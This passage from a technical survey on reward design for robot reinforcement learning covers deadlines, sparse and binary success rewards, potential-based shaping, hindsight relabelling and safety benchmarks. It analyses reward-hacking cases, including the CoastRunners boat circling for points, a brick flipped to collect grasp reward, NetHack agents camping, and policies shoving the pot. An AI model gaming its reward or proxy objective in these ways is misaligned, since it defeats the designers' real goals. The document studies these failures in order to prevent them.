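If the designer cares about a deadline, the simplest solution is to reward success without discounting, under a time limit that is part of the task. This maximizes P(T ≤ H), the probability that the completion time T is within the limit H. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, compare this with minimizing expected time, using a commuter as the example. The car is fastest on average, at 33 minutes, but takes 71 in heavy traffic. The train gets the commuter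 to work within 40 minutes in 99 per cent of cases, so it is the best choice for a 40-minute deadline. The bicycle always takes 45 minutes, so it is the right choice for a commuter who must be certain of arriving within that time.

A short deadline can also put A ahead of B in the example with the can, reversing their ranking by undiscounted success. With a limit of 50 steps, A still succeeds 80 per cent of the time and B never does.

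### A reaching arm trained in three ways

In the experiment with the two-jointed arm, Vasan and colleagues trained 30 policies with each of the three rewards, using the same algorithm and settings throughout.

| | Guiding reward | Contact reward | Minimum-time reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 1 inside the target, minus the distance to it elsewhere | 1 inside the target, 0 elsewhere | −1 |
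| Ending | After 1,000 steps | After 1,000 steps | When the fingertip is in the target and has almost stopped |
| Learning | Fast | Somewhat slower | Slowest and most variable |

Vasan and colleagues then ran the finished policies in 500 episodes of 5,000 steps each. The minimum-time policies were three times as fast as the policies trained on the guiding reward at reaching the larger target, and about twice as fast at reaching the smaller one. They also spent over 500 more steps on the target. When scored with the guiding reward, the minimum-time policies matched the policies trained on it for the larger target and beat them for the smaller one. A policy can therefore score higher on a reward it never received than policies trained to maximize that reward.

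This result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the success criterion changed along with it. Only the minimum-time version required the arm to slow down almost to a stop. The other policies did poorly on the minimum-time task mainly because they struggled to meet this requirement, which wasn't part of their training. An arm that arrives almost at rest is also more likely to stay there, so the velocity requirement alone might explain much of the extra time on the target.

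The discount factor gives another reason to doubt that the reward made the difference. Vasan and colleagues present the minimum-time reward as needing no discount, but they trained with γ = 0.99. Consider a policy that spends n steps outside the target and then stays inside it. If the algorithm treats time limits as truncations, its value is

$$\text{contact: } \frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} = 100\,\gamma^n \qquad\qquad \text{minimum-time: } -\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} = 100\,\gamma^n - 100$$

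The two values always differ by exactly 100, so both rewards favour early arrival equally strongly. The better results must come from the velocity condition or the learning process. One plausible cause is that the minimum-time reward gives the arm more practice. With the contact reward, an arm that needs 100 steps to reach the target makes one approach per 1,000-step episode and stays there for the remaining 900 steps. With the minimum-time reward, the episode ends on arrival, so the same arm makes about ten approaches in 1,000 steps. A fairer comparison would use a contact reward with the same velocity condition and end the episode on arrival.

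### Predicting whether a sparse reward will work

With a minimum-time reward, a robot gets no useful feedback until it first reaches the goal. Vasan and colleagues therefore looked for a way to predict, before training, whether the robot would learn. They let an untrained policy act at random for 20,000 steps and counted how often it reached the goal. In simulation, policies learned better on tasks and time limits where this count was higher.

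A longer time limit gives the robot more time to find the goal, but it can also leave the robot stuck somewhere uninformative for longer. With a seven-jointed Franka arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave about 13 hits each, while a limit of 30 seconds gave 8.

Vasan and colleagues treat ten hits per 20,000 steps as enough. At that rate, the algorithm's memory of 100,000 steps contains about 50 hits, and a random batch of 256 steps includes one about an eighth of the time. They applied the rule to four real robots: two arms that had to bring a camera or fingertip close to a target, and two wheeled robots that had to drive up to a sticky note or a charger. Each robot learned from scratch using camera images. Hits averaged 11 to 19 at the time limits that met the threshold, and the robots learned their tasks in five runs each, with 1.1 to 4.4 hours of experience, not counting resets. These runs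 support the claim that meeting the threshold is enough, but they don't show whether learning fails below it, since every task had a time limit that met the threshold.

On the two arms, the minimum-time policies were only slightly faster than policies trained with a guiding reward, but they stayed on target longer. The stated criteria for ending these tasks depend on how much of the image the target fills, not on velocity. This fits the suspicion that a velocity condition contributed to the larger differences in simulation, but the guiding reward also differed.

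When the arm ran out of time in the minimum-time task, it moved to a new starting position with the same target, and the step count continued. Vasan and colleagues argue that the time limit is therefore a setting of the learning method, which designers can change without changing the task. But the limit can still change which policy is better. If policy A gets a fresh start after every L steps without success, it needs 10 + 0.25L steps on average, which is fewer than B's 60 only when L is below 200. Once the robot is in use, there may also be nobody to give it a fresh start.

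### When every attempt gets the same score

Vision-language-action models usually begin reinforcement learning with some ability to do the task, so getting a first success is less of a problem. *PolicyTrim* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods that compare groups of attempts have relied on a binary success reward for these models. This reward is undiscounted, so speed and care earn nothing extra. Groups with only successes or only failures contribute nothing to training, as happened in Li and colleagues' work.

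Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, calculate what this costs. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and a group has G attempts, the expected number of attempts needed for one useful group is

$$\frac{G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

With groups of eight, it takes about 8 attempts on average to get a group containing both successes and failures at a success rate of 50 per cent, 14 at 10 or 90 per cent, and 104 at 1 or 99 per cent. Learning therefore takes many more attempts both when the robot can barely do the task and when it has nearly mastered it. In the second case, further training could still make the robot faster or gentler, but the reward doesn't favour either improvement.

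Episodes can get shorter during training even without a reward for speed. In *VLA-RL*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2025) saw this on long household tasks from LIBERO and concluded that their model was learning more efficient movements. But their training objective included a discount, which favours early success, and an extra reward for intermediate steps, so their evidence doesn't show that binary rewards make robots faster.

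Part of the drop in average episode length may also come from the higher success rate alone. Suppose successes take 250 steps and failures run to a limit of 500. If the success rate rises from 54 to 60 per cent, the average episode shrinks from 365 to 350 steps, even if the successful episodes are no faster. The success rate on these tasks rose by about this much, from 53.7 to 59.8 per cent. Plotting the length of successful episodes separately would show how much faster the robot became.

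### Paying for fewer steps

PolicyTrim rewards speed directly. A failed attempt earns 0, and a successful attempt that takes S steps earns

$$1 + \frac{\max(0,\; S_{\text{base}} - S)}{S_{\text{base}}} - P$$

Here $S_{\text{base}}$ is about 1.3 times the average length of the original policy's successes, and P is a penalty for taking an unusual number of steps compared with the other successes in the group.

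The speed term can make an unreliable policy score higher than a reliable one. If training starts from policy B, $S_{\text{base}}$ is 78. If we ignore the penalty, a success at step 10 earns 1.87 and one at step 60 earns 1.23. A's expected reward is 0.8 × 1.87, or 1.50, which is higher than B's 1.23. It would still be higher if A succeeded only two times in three.

The same thing happened in a milder form when Wang and colleagues trained a model called π0.5 on one set of LIBERO tasks.

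| Training | Success (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 97.8 | 108.3 |
| Speed term only | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Speed term and penalty | 97.5 | 61.6 |
| Full method | 98.3 | 59.8 |

With only the speed term, the policy lost about four percentage points of reliability. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to lucky short attempts that earned large rewards but couldn't be repeated consistently. The penalty reduces those rewards, and adding it restored reliability while making the policy even faster. But the penalty is based only on comparisons between successes. If every attempt in a group used policy A, every success would take ten steps and none would be penalized. The penalty therefore protects against flukes, but not against a risky method that the policy has already adopted.

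The full method also trains the model to carry out more actions before it processes a new image. On another set of LIBERO tasks, the number of actions per image rose from 5 to 15, while the average number of steps fell from 125.0 to 64.3, a reduction of 48.6 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 51.4 per cent, which is the share of steps that remained.) Together, the two changes made the robot 5.83 times as fast, with a factor of about three from processing images less often and 1.9 from taking fewer steps. In three tasks on a real arm, the robot was on average 1.86 times as fast, with no loss of success.

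### Paying for cleaner attempts

Prism-GRPO adds a score for the quality of the movement instead of its speed. The reward is

$$R = \text{success} + \lambda q$$

where success is 0 or 1 and q is between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, q depends on the largest force applied to any object other than the one the robot should handle, and λ is 0.2. A failure therefore earns at most 0.2 and a success at least 1. Unlike Li and colleagues' algorithm, Prism-GRPO doesn't divide the scores by the group's standard deviation, since that would make small differences in quality count as much as the difference between success and failure.

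Deng and colleagues trained policies on four RoboTwin tasks with five random seeds each. With their new reward, policies needed 22 to 56 per cent fewer attempts to match the best success rate reached with the binary reward. The largest saving was in lifting a pot, where training discarded 70 per cent of the earliest attempts under the binary reward and almost none under the new one.

Some of this benefit may come from breaking ties. When Deng and colleagues replaced q with random numbers at the same weight, they still saved 24 per cent of attempts in the can-moving task, compared with 41 per cent with the real score. In the pot task, training with random numbers never reached the target success rate, so the content of the score also matters.

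Every success earns more than every failure, but this doesn't mean that trying always earns more than not trying. An arm that never moves touches nothing and earns the full quality score, or λ. An arm that tries, succeeds with probability p and has an average quality of $\bar q$ earns $p + \lambda \bar q$. Trying is better only if

$$p > \lambda(1-\bar q)$$

With λ = 0.2 and an average quality of 0.5, the policy needs a success rate above 10 per cent before trying earns more reward on average than not trying. Deng and colleagues' guarantee that the quality score won't hold back success assumes that the two goals don't pull the policy in opposite directions, which they couldn't verify directly in a full-sized model. In their four tasks, the quality score did not stop the policies from improving. At λ = 1, when a perfectly clean failure can earn as much as a success, the saving in the can task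 fell from 41 to 3 per cent.

In the can task, some policies took a stranger shortcut than pushing the can. They left the can where it was and shoved the pot towards it, which the success test accepted. Deng and colleagues counted a success as a shove if the pot moved at least 10 centimetres. Across seeds, the share of shoves ranged from 0.7 to 7.0 per cent with the binary reward and from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent with Prism-GRPO. It reached 20 per cent with RL-ZVP, which breaks ties using the policy's uncertainty about its actions. The force score discourages the shove because the pot is not the object the robot should handle.

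On a real arm, shoving worked less well because the pot moved much less than in simulation. In 25 trials per method, Prism-GRPO moved the can properly 6 times and never shoved the pot. The binary reward led to 4 proper successes and 1 shove, and RL-ZVP led to 2 proper successes and 5 shoves. With so few trials, the difference between 6 and 4 could easily be chance, and even the best policy failed about three quarters of the time.

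## Rewards for partial progress

A policy rewarded only for success learns nothing until it first succeeds, and in many tasks a policy that acts at random never will. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of n bits. The agent flips one bit per step, has n steps to match a target pattern, and gets −1 for every step on which the bits don't match. A standard algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible patterns. With 40 bits there are about a trillion, and encouraging the agent to explore more widely doesn't help, because it could visit only a tiny share of them.

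Designers therefore add rewards for partial progress, which can replace one problem with another. In NetHack, a computer game from 1987, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are too rare to learn from. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which turned the game into a test for learning agents, uses the in-game score to measure progress. The score depends partly on how deep the player has gone, how many monsters it has killed and how much gold it has collected. According to the paper, the score is a sensible proxy, but maximizing it would probably not be enough to win, since experts can win while keeping their score low.

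Dharna and colleagues recount that many high-scoring agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge "camped" in the early levels and killed monsters there instead of going deeper. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) attributes such strategies to the teams. Some entries were hand-written programs, so people trying to raise the score may have arrived at the same behaviour as the training algorithms. The best agents' median score was still several orders of magnitude below that of a typical human win.

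*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still uses the change in score as the reward, but also reports a measure of progress based on how likely human players are to win from a given stage. This measure makes camping visible in the results, but doesn't remove the incentive to camp.

### Making loops worthless

Rewarding partial progress can teach the wrong behaviour, as it did in an early bicycle experiment. According to Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on reward shaping, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

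In Klassen's simplified version, each move gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 in total and a step back gives -1. Stepping forward and then back gives a net reward of 1, so without discounting, an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

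Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is usually higher for states closer to success. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

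If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal and γ is 1, a step forward earns an extra 3 and a step back loses 3. These extra rewards cancel, so going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, the same as before the designer added them.

The same cancellation happens on any path. Over N steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

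The potentials in between cancel, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Without discounting, a loop that returns to its starting state therefore earns nothing extra. If γ is below 1, the episode never ends, and the potential is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, leaving a total of −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy's return from a given state changes by this same amount, so the best policy stays the best and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

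The extra reward for a single step can still look wrong. Suppose the potential is minus the distance in metres from the can to its target, the can is 0.4 metres away, and γ is 0.99. An arm that does nothing earns an extra 0.99 × (−0.4) + 0.4, or 0.004, at every step. With discounting, this adds up to 0.4 over an endless episode. But an arm that moves the can to the target and leaves it there earns the same extra reward in total, so doing nothing has no advantage.

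Ng and colleagues also proved that no other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, is safe in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment works. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check that it is.

A good potential is an estimate of how much reward the agent can still expect from each state. With a perfect estimate, the agent would only have to look one step ahead. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, an agent crosses a grid, receiving a reward of −1 per step, and about a fifth of its moves go in an unintended direction. They used minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential. Potentials of this kind substantially reduced learning time. Wiewiora (2011) proved that for some algorithms, adding rewards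 based on a potential has the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at that potential and letting experience correct them.

The guarantee covers which policy is best but not which policy the agent will find in a limited time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful robot learning has used simpler progress rewards that lack the guarantee.

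### The potential at the end of an episode

When an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and it depends on where the episode ends, which the agent can influence. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two endings from a state with a potential of 0. The table shows the returns for γ = 0.99.

| | Reward | Potential | Return with shaping | Return with shaping and a final potential of 0 |
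|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ending | 0 | 1,000 | 990 | 0 |
| Second ending | 100 | 10 | 109.9 | 100 |

The second ending is better, but with these potentials, shaping makes the agent choose the first for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero at every ending restores the correct choice. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the extra reward on the last move instead, but this only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the endings can also have different potentials.

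The correction can make finishing look like a punishment. If the can's state has a potential of 8 just before the episode ends, the last step brings an extra reward of −8. The robot can't gain by waiting, because with γ = 0.99, staying at a potential of 8 brings a penalty of 0.08 per step, and these discounted penalties also add up to 8. Without discounting, waiting would bring no penalty, so the theory then requires that every policy eventually end the episode.

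The correction also explains why adding a constant c to every reward can change the best policy when episodes vary in length. Adding c is the same as shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. To keep the best policy unchanged, designers would also need to give a final reward of c/(1 − γ), the value of receiving c forever, when the episode ends. They normally leave this out.

The NetHack reward has a similar flaw because the agent keeps its score when the game ends. The change in score from one step to the next has the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with the score as the potential and no discounting. If the designer subtracted the final score at the end of the game, the points would cancel out, and only a separate reward for winning could make one policy better than another.

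Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever a training episode stops, including at a time limit. This is correct for an algorithm that treats the time limit as the end of the task. An algorithm that bootstraps at the limit should keep the usual potential there, because its estimate of future return already reflects that potential.

### The circling boat

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but they score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score that found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

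After each circle, the boat and the targets were back where they had been, but the agent had more points, all from the targets. A reward based on a potential function of those positions would have added up to zero over the circle. Krakovna and colleagues therefore classify the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy.

But this description treats finishing the race as the real reward, and the agent's reward didn't directly include progress round the course. If OpenAI had only stopped circling from increasing the total reward, the agent would still have had no reason to finish. Fixing this requires both a reward for finishing and a reward for progress that the agent can't collect repeatedly, such as one derived from a potential based on the distance left to the finish.

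Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have circled forever if the course had lacked a lagoon or the targets had been in different places. They describe a similar loop in the strategy game StarCraft II, where agents earned rewards for damaging enemy units. Some enemies' shields grow back, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. The agents would have gained nothing from this loop if they had lost reward whenever a shield grew back.

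### The flipped brick

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes the simulated arm that turned a Lego brick over instead of stacking it on another. Rewarded only for stacking, the arm didn't learn the task from its normal starting positions, so the researchers added rewards for the earlier stages.

| Stage | Condition | Reward |
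|---|---|---|
| Reach | The gripper is close to the brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The brick is on top of the other brick | 1 |

The grasp condition works only if the brick cannot be that high unless the arm is holding it. While designing the rewards, Popov and colleagues at one point measured the height of the wrong part of the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its underside. Turning the brick over raised the underside without a grasp, so the arm received the grasping reward for flipping the brick. It never received the stacking reward because it never stacked anything.

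This failure differs from the boat's because, with the amounts in the table, the arm's best policy would still be to stack. Popov and colleagues treat a return above 100 in a 150-step episode as reliable stacking, so the arm must collect these rewards at every step. Flipping the brick and leaving it there therefore earns at most 37.5, while stacking within 50 steps earns about 100. The arm probably learned to flip the brick because flipping is much easier to discover than stacking, although the amounts may have been different when this happened. A potential-based version would have given the arm 0.25 once for the flip and nothing for leaving the brick upside down, so flipping alone would have earned far less.

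In another failed version, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 steps remain and holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, or 15 in total. An attempt to stack earns nothing for five steps, then 1 per step for the other 55 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Attempting to stack earns more on average only if it succeeds more than about 27 per cent of the time, and the arm won't reach that rate if it never makes an attempt.

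Popov and colleagues eventually added two rewards that rose smoothly, one as the gripper approached the brick and the other as the brick approached its target position. The arm learned the whole task with both rewards, but got no further than grasping without the second.

### Rewriting Meta-World's rewards

Progress rewards can also force a particular method on a robot without creating a loophole. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta-World+* that the benchmark's first rewards were all adapted from the reward for a single task, in which the arm had to carry an object past a wall. That reward led the arm to move above the object, go down, close the gripper, rise high enough to clear any walls, move above the goal and go down again. For other tasks, the developers removed the steps that didn't apply. On some tasks, even a policy that earned a high reward would not succeed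 often.

The developers then wrote new rewards for all 50 tasks. They wanted the rewards to let a standard algorithm learn each task within 20 million steps, to be on a similar scale across tasks, and to depend only on the current situation. They also wanted to prevent movements that were obviously due to the reward rather than the success criterion, such as rising to avoid a wall that isn't there.

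Each new reward combines several conditions, such as "the gripper is near the object", and scores each between 0 and 1. To require two conditions with scores a and b, the developers use the formula

$$\frac{ab}{a+b-ab}$$

If a is 1, the result is b, so a condition that the robot already meets stops affecting the reward. The designer can therefore keep the arm away from an obstacle without influencing how it moves elsewhere.

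The developers found it difficult to fully achieve learnability, freedom of movement and a common scale together. The standard algorithm reached a success rate of about 90 per cent in at least 45 tasks. But the rewards still contain a lot of information about key stages, such as whether the gripper is holding the object, and a little about avoiding obstacles. A policy that met the success criterion without grasping the object could therefore still lose reward.

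McLean and colleagues compared the old and new rewards on a set of ten tasks. With the new rewards, the success rates of three algorithms that learn all ten tasks at once rose from 71.4 to 84.9 per cent, from 26.2 to 73.6 per cent, and from 61.4 to 83.2 per cent. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to the new rewards' more consistent scale, which makes returns easier to predict, so the comparison doesn't show that giving the robot more freedom helped it learn.

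### Learning from the goal a failed attempt did reach

Some methods help the agent learn without adding progress rewards. Andrychowicz and colleagues developed one because designing good progress rewards takes expertise and knowledge of the task. They also tried simple distance rewards in three robot tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. To their surprise, the robot learned none of the tasks from these rewards, with or without the new method. In some experiments, it learned not to touch the box at all. They suggest that losing reward for moving the box the wrong way discouraged it from practising. However, Plappert and colleagues later trained policies on distance rewards in similar tasks.

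Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced *hindsight experience replay*, which also helped Plappert and colleagues' robot hand to learn. The policy receives the goal as an input, so it can learn to reach many different goals. Suppose the robot has to push a box 20 centimetres but moves it only 12. The algorithm stores the attempt with the original goal, under which every step earned −1. It also stores a copy with the box's final position as the goal, and recalculates the rewards. The attempt succeeds in the copy, and the policy learns how to move a box 12 centimetres. As it learns to move the box further, it becomes more likely to reach the original goal.

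With this method, the agent solved the bit-flipping task with up to 50 bits. The standard algorithm failed at all three robot tasks without relabelling and solved them almost perfectly with it. The best version picked four or eight new goals for each step from states the robot reached later in the same episode. When Andrychowicz and colleagues transferred the lifting policy to a real robot, it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with small random errors in the measured positions, it succeeded in all five.

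The method requires a way to name a goal that each state satisfies and to recalculate the reward for that goal. This is easy when the goal is a position, but harder when a person judges success. The algorithm must also learn from attempts that differ from what the current policy would do. The algorithm Li and colleagues used for the can task learns from fresh attempts by the current policy, and Plappert and colleagues listed combining relabelling with such algorithms as an open problem.

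Relabelling can also credit an action for a result that happened by chance. Plappert and colleagues imagine an action that moves the agent to a random state and ends the episode. Wherever the agent lands, the relabelled attempt makes the action look like a perfect way to get there. They had not seen this cause problems in practice.

Relabelling also does not fix a success criterion that leaves something out. If the goal includes only the can's position, relabelling turns an attempt that knocks the can over into a successful example of moving it to where it came to rest.

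### Starting near the goal

Starting some episodes partway through the task also makes success more common. Suppose a robot grasps an object by chance in 1 per cent of attempts, and then places it correctly by chance in 1 per cent of those. It succeeds once in 10,000 attempts from the beginning, but once in 100 if it starts with the object in its gripper. Once it has learned to place the object, a lucky grasp is much more likely to lead to success.

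Popov and colleagues tried two ways of starting episodes partway through a brick-stacking task. In the first, the arm sometimes started with the brick in its gripper, but the policy still couldn't learn from the stacking reward alone. In the second, a policy that could already do the task ran for a random number of steps before the learning policy took over, and the stacking reward was then enough. All the policies trained this second way learned the task within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots, and could do it from the normal starting positions.

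This method doesn't change the success criterion, but it requires a way to put the robot into useful intermediate states. In a simulator, that may take only a few lines of code. On a real robot, it takes a person or an existing policy that can do at least part of the task. The choice of starting states can also favour one way of doing the task. If the robot often starts with the can in its gripper, it gets more practice at carrying than at pushing, even though either would meet the criterion.

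### Practising other tasks

An *auxiliary task* is an extra task the agent practises because it may help with the main one. For example, the robot could practise grasping in some episodes and stacking in others, with a separate reward for each and an input that indicates the current task. The robot then gets no grasping reward during stacking episodes, so that reward doesn't encourage it to keep holding the brick when it should be stacking.

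Andrychowicz and colleagues tested a simple form of this idea, in which the extra tasks were the same as the main one but with different goals. Their policies learned faster when the goals varied than when every training episode had the same goal, so they recommend training on several goals even if only one matters. In their lifting task, varying the goals so that the target was sometimes on the table also removed the need to start half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper.

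Auxiliary tasks help only if the agent can use what it learns from them in the main task. Reaching different points on a table clearly has a lot in common with reaching one particular point, but the benefit of less similar tasks is harder to predict. Practice on an unrelated task takes training time and can interfere with the main task if both share a network.

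## What happens on the way: damage, side effects and safety

The criteria so far concern whether the can arrives, when, and how fast. A robot can meet all of them and still dent the can, scrape the table or knock over a glass. A success reward reflects such damage only if the damage changes the chance of success.

Training on success alone can discourage damaging behavior, encourage it, or do neither. Dropping the can usually spoils the attempt, so training discourages drops. Pressing the can hard against the pot may stop it from sliding, in which case training would encourage pressing. Hitting a glass at the edge of the table makes no difference to where the can ends up, so training neither encourages nor discourages it, and whether the glass gets broken depends on how the arm happens to move.

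### Unsafe successes

*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measures how often robots break safety rules in simulated household tasks. The rules cover eight kinds of hazard, including collisions, unstable grasps, spills and reaching into a half-open drawer. Many rules depend on the order of events, so checking only the final state would miss violations. For example, a gripper that has touched raw food must not pick up a clean bowl before a cleaning step.

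Each rule is a temporal-logic formula, which a small state machine checks during the episode. When the robot breaks a rule, the machine records the violation and resets once the robot recovers, so it can count repeated violations in one episode.

Huang and colleagues ran five policies on 50 tasks from RoboCasa365 and seven on 40 tasks from LIBERO, with 50 episodes per task. On RoboCasa365, the policies broke at least one rule in 29 to 42 per cent of episodes. On LIBERO, the range was 3 to 27 per cent, but its tasks are shorter and some of the rules never apply there. Violations on RoboCasa365 increased considerably with task length, from an average of 12 per cent of episodes for the simplest tasks to 60 per cent for the longest.

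A robot that freezes breaks few rules, so Huang and colleagues also divided violations by the number of times a rule applied. By this measure, failed episodes were 1.7 to 7 times as risky as successful ones, which fits the idea that careless handling often spoils the task. But every policy also broke rules in successful episodes. In plating and serving tasks, successful episodes had about 0.10 violations per occasion, compared with 0.06 for all episodes. Huang and colleagues conclude that the robots reached the goal through unsafe contact. The figures pool different rules, so the rate may also be higher because robots that get further into these tasks meet a riskier mix of situations.

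The policies learned the benchmark tasks by imitating demonstrations, with the possible exception of one whose RoboCasa365 training data is unpublished, so these faults don't show that a success reward made the robots behave carelessly. In RoboCasa365, the same rules flagged 0.73 per cent of the checks on human demonstrations and 6.6 per cent of those on the policies, so most of the violations probably come from imprecise copying rather than from bad habits in the demonstrations.

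Better task performance did not make the policies safer per occasion. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of GR00T N1.5, each trained on a different set of demonstrations. The success rate rose from 17.8 to 54.7 per cent across the three, while safety violations per occasion stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The most successful version held objects more steadily than the least successful one, but it more often missed the intended container when transferring things.

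An imitation policy has no reward to change, so Huang and colleagues also tried asking for care in the written instruction. A long list of safety rules cut success from 43.9 to 6.9 per cent and the share of episodes with a violation only from 71.8 to 65.1 per cent. (These violation rates are about twice those in the main experiments with what appears to be the same policy, so only the comparison within this test means much.)

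### Similar success, different damage

*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) measured collisions, slips, smoothness and path length in eight simulated two-arm tasks. The policies had also learned from demonstrations. Across the eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate did best in only 34 of 104 comparisons on the other measures. When stacking two blocks, one policy succeeded in 4 per cent of episodes and another in 6 per cent, but the first hit its own arms 23.6 times per episode and the second 2.0 times. Their episodes were about equally long, so extra time doesn't explain the difference.

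Contact does not always cause damage, though. People operating the robot made 6.4 contacts with the surroundings per episode when turning a valve and none when lifting a pot. Turning a valve requires touching it, so penalizing every contact would penalize doing the task.

*RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,301 recorded episodes of real robots from 23 sources. A language model labelled the episodes, and people reviewed about half of the labels. A harmful event, such as a collision or spill, occurred in 33.2 per cent of the episodes. Among the successful ones, 38.9 per cent involved harm, a repeated attempt at some step, or both. Several sources had collected failures and anomalies on purpose, so these shares don't measure how often robots cause harm in general. The figures also pool 15 kinds of robot without separating them by training method, so we can't attribute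 them to a reward.

### Sorting successes by what happened

The household policies that Shukla and colleagues trained did learn from rewards. To find out how these policies succeeded, the researchers built a system that labels each episode automatically. For picking up an object, it works as follows:

1. At every step, the simulator checks for five events. The gripper touches the object, grasps it or drops it, the robot meets the success criterion, or the total force of the robot's collisions passes 5,000 newtons.
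2. The system adds each event to a list in the order in which it occurs.
3. Fixed rules turn the list into exactly one label. The list "contact, grasp, success", with nothing else in it, counts as a straightforward success. A list that also contains a drop before the final success counts as a winding one.

The table gives the results for policies that each specialized in one object, in the apartments used for training.

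| What happened | Share of episodes (%) |
|---|---|
| Success without a drop or excessive force | 67.26 |
| Success after dropping the object and picking it up again | 6.15 |
| Success, then dropping the object for good | 0.20 |
| Success, then excessive force | 8.13 |
| Failure through excessive force | 12.40 |
| Other failures | 5.85 |

The success rate of 81.75 per cent therefore includes 14.48 percentage points from episodes with a drop or excessive force. For one object, a can of potted meat, the specialized policy succeeded in 81.65 per cent of episodes, compared with 75.50 per cent for a policy trained on all objects. But in 28.77 per cent of episodes, the specialized policy succeeded and then exceeded the force limit, compared with 13.59 per cent for the general policy. Shukla and colleagues had chosen which version of each policy to keep without counting anything that happened after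 the first success.

The labels also let researchers choose which episodes another policy should imitate. To test this, Shukla and colleagues used a task in which the robot puts groceries away. Their trained policies succeeded about equally often by releasing the object within 15 centimetres of the goal and by dropping it into place from further away. The researchers made one set of demonstrations with only careful placements, one with only drops and one with half of each, using 500 demonstrations per object. They then trained an imitator on each set.

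| Demonstrations | Placements per drop | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Placements only | 3.17 | 45.73 |
| Half and half | 0.58 | 50.30 |
| Drops only | 0.45 | 49.21 |

Filtering clearly shifted the behaviour, but the imitator trained only on placements still dropped the object in about a quarter of the episodes classed as drops or placements. Training on an even mix of the two also led to more drops than placements. Shukla and colleagues suggest that dropping is easier to learn because it involves only one number, the gripper command, while placing requires seven for the arm.

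Navasardyan and colleagues found a similar effect when they selected demonstrations by a quality score, which starts at 5 for a completed task and loses points for harm and repeated attempts. They trained imitators to put objects in a basket, using equal amounts of data chosen in different ways, and tested each in 200 new scenes. With the smallest training set, imitators trained on any successful demonstrations caused harm in 40.1 per cent of test episodes, compared with 31.9 per cent for those trained on the highest-scoring demonstrations. Selecting the highest scores also raised the success rate from 91.4 to 95.9 per cent. With four times as much data, the difference in harm shrank to about two percentage points.

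Filtering needs no penalty and no further trial and error, but it can only select from behaviour that some policy or person already produces. If every success involves a hard impact, filtering leaves no gentle demonstrations to imitate.

### When leaving something out is costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when optimizing an incomplete objective makes people worse off. Its model describes each state s of the world by L attributes, which are numbers measuring things a person cares about. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which combinations of attribute values are possible, and each attribute k has a lowest possible value $b_k$. Both C and the person's utility U are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. The robot optimizes a *proxy*, a continuous, strictly increasing function of only some of the attributes, and eventually raises it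 as high as possible.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could increase its proxy score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the slack this creates in the constraint to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

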